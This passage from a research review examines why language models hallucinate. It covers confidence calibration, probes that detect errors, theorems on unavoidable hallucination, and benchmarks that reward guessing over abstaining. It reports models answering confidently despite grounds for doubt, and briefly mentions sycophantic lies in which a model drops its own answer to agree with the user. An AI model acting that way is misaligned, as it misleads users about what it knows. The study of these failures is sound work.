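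The gap between estimated and actual success was far larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it succeeded on only 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by giving every problem a 10% chance. The model chose the problems it was most hopeful about, so the result is weak evidence about its estimates for conjectures in general. Even so, a calibrated model would have solved at least half of the problems it picked.

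Newer models show signs of progress. In the portrait test, most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models from July were nearly calibrated. The July models' confidence also tracked correctness more closely. Smaller open models are much further behind. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine with up to 24 billion parameters. The models' average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 26 to 57 points on the questions they answered.

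### The argument for a discrimination gap

Yona and colleagues accept that researchers can extract well-calibrated confidence from language models, but argue that removing errors also requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They report that AUROC, a measure of discrimination, clusters between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At that level, a model that withholds enough answers to remove most of its errors also withholds many correct ones. They conjecture from this, the track record of probes, and the existence of confident errors that the information needed to separate truth from error is often absent even from the model's activations.

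The main evidence for the range comes from Farquhar and colleagues. They tested LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion) on five sets of questions. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe on the final activations. Yona and colleagues also cite Savage and colleagues (2025), who got an AUROC of at most 0.79 from GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues (2025), who got 0.68 to 0.72 from GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

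All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Semantic entropy worked about equally well on small and large ones, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81, which suggests that size alone doesn't close the gap. But Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with size and might become competitive in very capable models. *ConfidenceBench* also gives some reason to think the best recent models discriminate better, although its questions are multiple-choice and many don't test factual recall.

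An AUROC also depends as much on the method as on the model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which counts every error as a hallucination, compared several methods on the same responses. The paper notes that earlier probes usually read the activations at the end of the response, although the part that can be wrong is often in the middle, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of Mistral 7B Instruct's response had an AUROC of 0.71. Moving the probe to the end of the answer itself raised this to 0.85. P(True) in its usual form scored 0.66.

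Changing the probe's location thus moved the result from the bottom of Yona and colleagues' range to the top, with no change to the model. The lower figures in the literature are best read as minimum estimates of how much information a model contains about its own errors. But 0.85 is still too low to remove most errors without also withholding many correct answers, and the improved probe scored slightly lower on Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 0.83.

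### Errors that look like knowledge

A single AUROC can also hide the difference between two groups of errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with birthplaces. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model may write "Portland" simply because it is a plausible city. Asked the same about Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, it may write "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. The second error draws on a real association, as a correct answer would.

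To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the block changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Unassociated errors were easy to detect. The probability of the answer token separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, and the best probe reached 0.93. For associated errors, token probability did no better than chance (0.49), and the best probe was weak (0.69).

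Associated errors made up 16% of the total. Weighting the two token-probability figures by these shares gives an overall AUROC of about 0.80, almost the same as Farquhar and colleagues' average. A stricter threshold would catch associated errors at about the same rate as it threw away correct answers, but a developer who saw only the overall AUROC might expect it to catch more errors of every kind.

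The problem is worst on familiar subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most-viewed Wikipedia subjects, or nearly three in ten of the errors, compared with only 1% of all answers about the least-viewed. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often, so they may meet these errors at a higher rate than the overall 16%.

Some of this follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues picked out the errors in which the model uses the subject's name much as it does in correct answers. Those errors should be the hardest to tell from correct answers. But Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern without that selection. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of response. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for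 questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

Confident errors also occur on facts the model can recall. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short preamble. In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students only need to pass a test and gain more by guessing than by leaving a blank. Each preamble made the models get some of these questions wrong.

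Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its margin over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the confident side. The two preambles produced many of the same confident errors, with an overlap of 28% for Mistral on TriviaQA, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 did no better than the 9-billion-parameter version.

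Post-training made the Mistral model more confident in its wrong answers. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. On its own, this could be the uniform inflation described earlier, since the model may have become more confident in its correct answers too.

This is good evidence against relying on output confidence alone, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the information. All three measures come from the model's output, so a probe might still have flagged the errors. The Alice and Bob preamble may also have encouraged wrong answers by prompting the model to imitate a weaker student. The model answers correctly without the preamble, so a system could catch many of these errors by asking again without it and comparing the answers.

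### Do probes work on new kinds of question?

A probe used in a product needs to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat a simple score based on token probabilities, which needs no training. The test was generous, because a probe that consistently marked right answers as wrong also counted as a success.

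Probes did, however, carry over fairly well among datasets that test factual recall, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. For closed-book questions, a signal specific to recall might be enough.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) improved on an ordinary probe in most tests on familiar datasets, but neither method worked reliably when trained on two datasets and tested on a third. Farquhar and colleagues had already found that their own probe got worse on unfamiliar data, and they list as an advantage of semantic entropy that it needs no labelled examples.

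Yona and colleagues treat these failures as evidence that the information is often missing. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, call that kind of inference flawed. A probe learns whatever distinguishes true from false in its training examples, which may include both a general signal and features specific to one topic. If it relies on the topic-specific features, it will fail on other topics even though the general signal is present.

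They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional world or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed almost completely (AUROC of about 0.55) to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on every kind, including the lies, so the activations do contain one general direction that works for all of them.

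This answers the claim that failed transfer proves absence, but it does not show that a probe can find a model's factual mistakes. Most of the statements were things a large model knows, such as the boiling point of water, and in the sycophancy test the model had already given a different answer of its own. A model that connects Obama's birth with Chicago may process the claim that he was born there just as it processes a true one. The combined probe was also trained on examples of every kind, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the general direction, its answers got slightly worse, which suggests that the model may make little use of this signal.

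Gekhman and colleagues provide better evidence on factual mistakes, because their probe sometimes ranked the right answer first on questions that the model never answered correctly. But they trained and tested it on the same four kinds of question. Yona and colleagues reply to this line of research that better probes may well ease the problem, but that a complete solution would need a representation of truth covering every obscure fact, which they doubt exists. A signal could still be useful without covering every fact. Several narrow probes, each for a common type of question, would already help.

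### No signal, or none found yet?

A failed probe cannot prove that a signal is absent, because a better probe might find it. But if models have no signal for associated errors, AUROC on those errors should level off at about the same value whichever layers, classifiers and amounts of training data researchers use, whereas if the signal is merely hard to extract, AUROC should keep rising as probes improve. Testing this requires reporting associated errors separately, as Cheang and colleagues recommend, since gains on easier errors could otherwise hide a plateau on these.

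Any improvement must also come from the model rather than the question. Meng and colleagues trained a classifier on the wording of their questions alone, without using a language model. It separated the answerable questions from those designed to be unanswerable with an AUROC of 0.98, using clues such as the words "observatory" and "composer". Cheang and colleagues detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 from the subject's Wikipedia page views alone. A probe with a similar score may have learned only which questions tend to be hard. One remedy is to have the probe compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, so that the question's difficulty is the same for both.

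It would also help to separate errors on facts the model has stored from errors on facts it lacks. If it has stored the right answer, its parameters contain information that could expose the error. A model that lacks the fact may still have the low confidence typical of unfamiliar subjects, but if it has also learned a strong false association, it may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

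If so, the chances of finding better signals are probably higher in frontier models, which had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, than in the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used in much of the probe research. Outsiders can't test this with probes, because they can't see the activations of closed models. But they can calculate an AUROC from the models' stated confidence percentages. Doing so for the latest models on hard factual questions would be a quick check on whether the range of 0.70 to 0.85 still holds.

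## Does learning from text make some hallucination unavoidable?

A model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer, so ignorance alone doesn't force it to state a falsehood. Several theorems show that learning to imitate text makes hallucination unavoidable, but each applies only to models that meet certain conditions, and a model that can abstain doesn't have to meet them.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the best-known of these results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has learned arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never seen the two numbers compared, but it can't work out a lunch that nobody reported. Roughly, the theorem is that a model with generative calibration will state falsehoods of this kind at least as often as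 true facts of this kind are missing from its training text. Every plausible falsehood counts as a hallucination here, even one given with doubt.

### How much does the training text leave out?

The Good–Turing method estimates how often facts missing from a collection of text would come up, even though nobody can list those facts. Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different local councillor's. Three of the ten documents give a birthday that appears only once, so the method estimates that 30% of further documents from the same source would give a birthday that the first ten lack.

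This is because a document removed at random from the ten can stand in for a new one. There is a 30% chance that it is one of the three one-offs, in which case the other nine don't contain its fact. Ten documents are too few for a reliable estimate, but the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of documents.

Suppose a model imitates this source well, so that about 30% of the birthdays it generates are also missing from its training text. The model has no information about which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

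Generative calibration is a precise definition of "imitates well". A model has it if, for every probability *z*, the statements that the model generates with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in the source. The model can therefore give a probability of 3% to each of two statements that make up 4% and 2% of the source. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move between statements to make these averages match.

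With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a modern training set. The third term is tiny for lunches, because the false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays that term is 300/364, or about 0.82, so this version of the bound is useful for them only if more than 82% of the facts are one-offs.

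Most of the theorem's assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in reality. The theorem assumes that every training document is true, contains at most one fact and describes a world that doesn't change. But it also assumes that, after training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, which makes the task harder. That assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn their habits.

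### From generating text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* as the successor to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed how to use a model that generates text to classify texts as valid or invalid. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must generate many errors.

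Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The judge faces a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. It looks up the probability that the model gives to each text, and calls the text valid if this is above 1/|E|. That is the probability each error would have if the model generated nothing but errors, all equally often. The judge's error rate on the test is err_iiv (for "is it valid"), and the model's own rate of generating errors is err. Theorem 1 states that:

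err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates each accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The judge may also reject valid texts, because the model gives them probabilities at or below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. A model that imitates the distribution well must also put about 10% of its probability on texts below the threshold, and δ is the difference between its actual figure and 10%. Very little of this probability can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most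 |V|/|E|. The rest must go to errors, so the model generates errors below the threshold at a rate of at least 10% − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

δ is a weak measure of generative miscalibration, since it compares the model with the text at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make it small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for confidence calibration. If δ is not zero, the model can reduce its training penalty by slightly raising or lowering the probability of everything above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty under that adjustment.

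The bound can be almost exact. Suppose the training distribution includes Marta Oldrey's birthday but the model's sample does not, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes err_iiv one half. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. By the theorem, the model errs at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.725%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

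### The singleton rate

Theorem 2 extends the result to models that respond to prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. "I don't know" counts as valid, so the ratio for birthdays is 2/364.

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which is random and so follows no pattern. The training text gives that answer some of the time and abstains the rest of the time. A question is a singleton if the text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

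err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This figure leaves out the formula's smaller terms. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the formula gives 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With 1 million examples it gives just under 8%, and with 10,000 it gives no bound.

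A better proof could not raise the bound much above 20%, because a learner can have perfect generative calibration and err at almost exactly the singleton rate. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes such a learner, which memorises every answer in its training text. On any other question, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

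This learner gets the singletons right. If one obituary gives Oldrey's birthday, the learner has memorised it. Its errors are about people whose birthdays the text never gives, and the singletons only indicate how often such people come up. Real models don't memorise perfectly, so they also get some facts wrong that are in the text, including in the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured.

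Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the learner abstains on each question as often as the people who wrote the text did. Those people abstained when they didn't know the answer, which is a poor guide to what the learner doesn't know.

The theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Every mention of Einstein's birthday counts toward the total, which lowers the singleton rate. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors than that rate suggests.

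### Facts without a pattern and models that miss one

The first cause of error that Kalai and colleagues identify is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. The second is that the model represents an existing pattern badly.

They illustrate the second cause with trigram models, an old type that chose each word from the previous two. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and do the same for a sentence that starts with "He". The last two words are the same in both sentences, so the model can't use the pronoun and must be wrong at least half the time. Theorem 4 covers cases like this, where there is exactly one right answer and no option to abstain:

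err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

C is the smallest number of options for any question, and opt is the lowest error rate that any judge built from this type of model can achieve. With two options and opt at one half, the bound is one half. The bound has no calibration term δ, because a model that isn't allowed to abstain will make these errors however well calibrated it is.

Modern models have similar weaknesses. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

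Invented book and article titles probably belong here too. Authors and publishers list their work in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A model that represents a pattern badly has an ordinary capability limit, which a better model can overcome, as R1 did for counting letters. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has a knowledge gap that greater capability can't fill.

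Neither cause explains why a model that could abstain gives an answer instead. In Theorem 3, the small δ explains this. The model answers because the text it imitates would have contained an answer. Kalai and Vempala say that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. Their theorem therefore supports the capability position less than the paper's title suggests, because the falsehoods come from successful imitation.

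### Models that escape the theorems

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never errs. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful system that never hallucinates. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala likewise caution that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

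These systems don't contradict the theorems, because they have a large δ. Suppose every birthday question in the training text is followed by an answer, and a model has learned the answers to 80% of the questions it gets. It gives those answers and responds "I don't know" to the other 20%, so it never errs. But "I don't know" never follows a birthday question in the training text, so δ is 20%, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%.

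This model loses very little utility by abstaining. If it had guessed instead, it would have been right once in 365 attempts, or on about 0.05% of all questions, and wrong on almost 20% of them.

The *Nature* paper concludes that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This refers only to generative calibration, which depends on how often the model says something compared with how often it appears in the training text. It is not an argument against honest confidence scores, whose calibration depends on how often the model is right. The model in the example can have perfect confidence calibration and a δ of 20%. It is 100% confident in the answers it has learned, and they are all right. If pressed to guess one of the other birthdays, it can give a date with 0.3% confidence, which is also accurate.

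Kalai and Vempala's paper and the 2025 preprint both illustrate the loss of calibration in post-training with OpenAI's GPT-4 results from a multiple-choice test. On such a test, the probability that the model generates "B" is also its confidence in B, so the two kinds of calibration are hard to tell apart. But under the theorems, a model can stop hallucinating without becoming overconfident, because it can depart from the training text by abstaining more.

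The ideal learner from Theorem 3 is also a clear case of unreported doubt. If its training text always gives an answer, the learner assigns a probability of 1 to a memorised date and 1/365 to each date for an unknown person. These probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, but it states both in the same way. At least in the ideal case, a developer could therefore prevent the hallucinations that Theorem 3 predicts by making the model act on its own probabilities. Real models are harder to fix because they also make errors that look like knowledge, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

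### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested Kalai and Vempala's relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, and the *Nature* paper cites their work as largely confirming it. They first trained bigram models, which choose each word based on the previous one, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often each record appeared. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate could be lower than the share of one-off facts without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose.

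They then made the models less calibrated on purpose by counting some training records an extra time. Repeating about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

Their other experiments used small neural models and 10,000 invented biographies. When 28% of the facts appeared only once, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. This cut hallucination in T5-small by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, whereas without the repetition it continued to improve slightly. But in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's assistants, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%.

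These experiments support the direction of the relation but not a precise formula. The effects varied so much in size between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns didn't treat the bound as an equation. Kalai and Vempala were the two reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper, so it is not a fully independent check. No comparable test exists for a frontier model, partly because outsiders can't count the facts that appear only once in its training text.

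The repetition also makes the model's output less varied, which is partly why the model makes fewer errors. Repetition works by making the model more likely to generate facts it has learned well, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may come to favour the repeated ones.

### Is giving up calibration enough?

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that a model can be bound to hallucinate even if it isn't calibrated. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements the model hasn't seen. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that innovates therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to 1 when falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.

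This result is about existence, and a falsehood that the model would generate once in a trillion attempts is enough to satisfy it. For users, the rate matters more. Das and Srivastava prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|))

If K/|U| is one in 100,000 and γ is 1%, at least 99.9% of the statements the model makes outside its training data are false. But if it makes such statements only once in a million attempts, this lower bound on its hallucination rate is also about one in a million. More training data can't eliminate hallucination in a model that still makes statements outside that data. Kalai and Vempala had needed an additional assumption to show this.

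This framework defines truth very narrowly. A statement is a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training data, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it correctly adds two numbers. The result is reasonable for facts like what someone ate for lunch or when they were born, but not for anything a model can infer. Das and Srivastava also tested simple word-sequence models on customer reviews and found that hallucination closely tracked innovation, but the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. A model can also avoid the hallucination the theorem predicts by repeating facts from its training data and otherwise abstaining, provided that "I don't know" was in the data too.

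Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no computable model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the single correct output for that input. They list all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, next to a list of all possible questions. They then define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, and a variation of the argument makes each one wrong on infinitely many questions.

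The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any list of models there is some possible set of right answers that every model on the list sometimes gets wrong. It constructs those answers to disagree with the models, so it gives no reason to think that facts about birthdays or bands resemble those answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that even infinitely many errors may be rare in practice if users hardly ever ask the questions that produce them. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult a database or search engine. Their argument doesn't settle what a system that may abstain can guarantee.

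### The trade-off with breadth

A model that repeats only what it has read is safe but not very useful. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) examine this trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. In their setting, a learner sees a growing number of valid examples from an unknown "language", which can stand for the set of all true statements. The learner is consistent if, in the long run, it generates only new valid statements, and it has breadth if it can generate all of them.

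A simple example shows why avoiding errors conflicts with covering every valid statement. Suppose the valid statements are either all the whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some unknown starting point upwards. The lowest number the learner has seen is −5. If it generates −6, it may be wrong, and because it sees only valid examples, nothing will ever correct it. A learner that never goes below the lowest number it has seen never errs, but it will always leave out infinitely many valid numbers if all whole numbers are valid.

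Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that a learner can always achieve consistency alone, for any countable list of candidate languages. In the example, it can do this by generating ever higher numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that achieving both consistency and breadth is impossible for most such lists, and that this applies to any system that generates text one token at a time. Allowing the learner to miss a finite number of valid statements doesn't help if the set of statements it can generate must eventually stop changing.

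These standards are strict. A model violates consistency if it could produce even one falsehood, however improbable, and no user needs a model that can state every truth it hasn't read. A model that abstains on birthdays it doesn't know gives up breadth but loses almost nothing of value. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses a more realistic standard that allows the learner a fixed rate of errors. It proves that for every such rate, there is a collection of languages on which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. It is still not known when a learner can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

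The conflict disappears if the learner also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the whole-number example, it can assume that every number is valid until someone tells it that −6 is not. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner with this kind of feedback can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list of languages, and they suggest that such feedback may be crucial for reducing hallucination without narrowing what a model can say. Pretraining text has no such labels, but post-training can supply them.

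## Why do models answer when they have grounds for doubt?

Assistants can say "I don't know", but they often answer questions they should decline. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The models' answers, all wrong, were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

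One explanation is that developers train and choose models using tests on which guessing never lowers the score. Another, from research on models' internal workings, is that some components make a model more likely to answer and others make it more likely to abstain. The two explanations are compatible, since the tests could explain why training favours answering, and the components could explain how a model comes to answer a particular question.

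### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining and can score better.

When a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model's best guess scores strictly better on average than abstaining. Suppose a question has *n* possible answers and at least one is right. Whatever the model's information, the probabilities that each answer is right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/*n* or more. Giving that answer earns at least 1/*n* of a point on average, which is more than zero even for an unknown birthday, where it is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs about the right answer, provided the number of possible responses is finite and some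 response other than abstaining would earn the point. The second condition fails on a trick question where the test counts "I don't know" as correct.

Developers compare scores when they choose training data, designs and training methods, so a change that makes a model guess more can look like an improvement. This can happen even if the model doesn't aim for a high score.

### The threshold rule

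The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so a model that maximises its score should answer when *p* is above this threshold, *t*, and abstain when it is below. Kalai and colleagues credit the approach to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

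| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A 3-point penalty for errors, with no credit for abstaining, sets the same threshold.

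A model has behavioural calibration if it follows this rule at any threshold it is given. Researchers can test this without asking the model for a confidence score, by changing the threshold and checking which questions it still answers.

Behavioural calibration does not require good discrimination. The invented model from earlier that has 60% confidence in every answer can follow the rule by answering all 100 questions at a threshold of 50% and none at 75%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 60 − 40 = 20 points at the 50% threshold. The model with 80% confidence in half its answers and 40% in the rest would answer only the first half and score 40 − 10 = 30. Better discrimination earns more points, but even a model with poor discrimination never has an expected score below zero if it follows the rule.

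### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine grade responses as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for reporting that it has no solution as for submitting a broken fix.

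The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that gives the user no meaningful help should get 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than an answer that contains hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. But its main score is accuracy, and a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

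The survey is good evidence that public leaderboards reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much leaderboards influence training. Developers also use other measures and can resist the pressure to guess. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA.

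### Telling the model what an error costs

If the penalty for wrong answers isn't stated, the model has no confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rules in the question. When they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

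The main experiment tested four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple check for hallucinations. In the check, the model answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. When the rules stated no penalty for errors, abstaining was pointless, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

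The table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rules hidden, no penalty | Rules hidden, penalty of 1 | Rules stated, no penalty | Rules stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
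| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and subtracting the second column from it gives the error rate. For GPT-5, the check cut errors from 44% to 14% of questions, but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although the check improved every score when the rules were stated.

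The gains also show that the models had usable grounds for doubt but did not act on them. Between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the answers that the check removed were wrong, depending on the model. Stating a penalty of 1 made the models act on some of these grounds, but comparing two answers still improved all four scores. In most of the remaining errors, the model either gave the same wrong answer twice or failed to detect that its two answers were inconsistent.

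With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rules. They would have done better by abstaining on everything. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and a share *e* incorrectly, its score at penalty *L* is *a* − *Le*. This is negative exactly when the accuracy of its answers, *a*/(*a* + *e*), is below the threshold *t*. So fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

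Poor discrimination alone cannot explain these scores, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can still avoid a negative score by abstaining on every question. The models behaved overconfidently, but they may have either overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well and failed to apply the rule. They did respond to the rules to some extent. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

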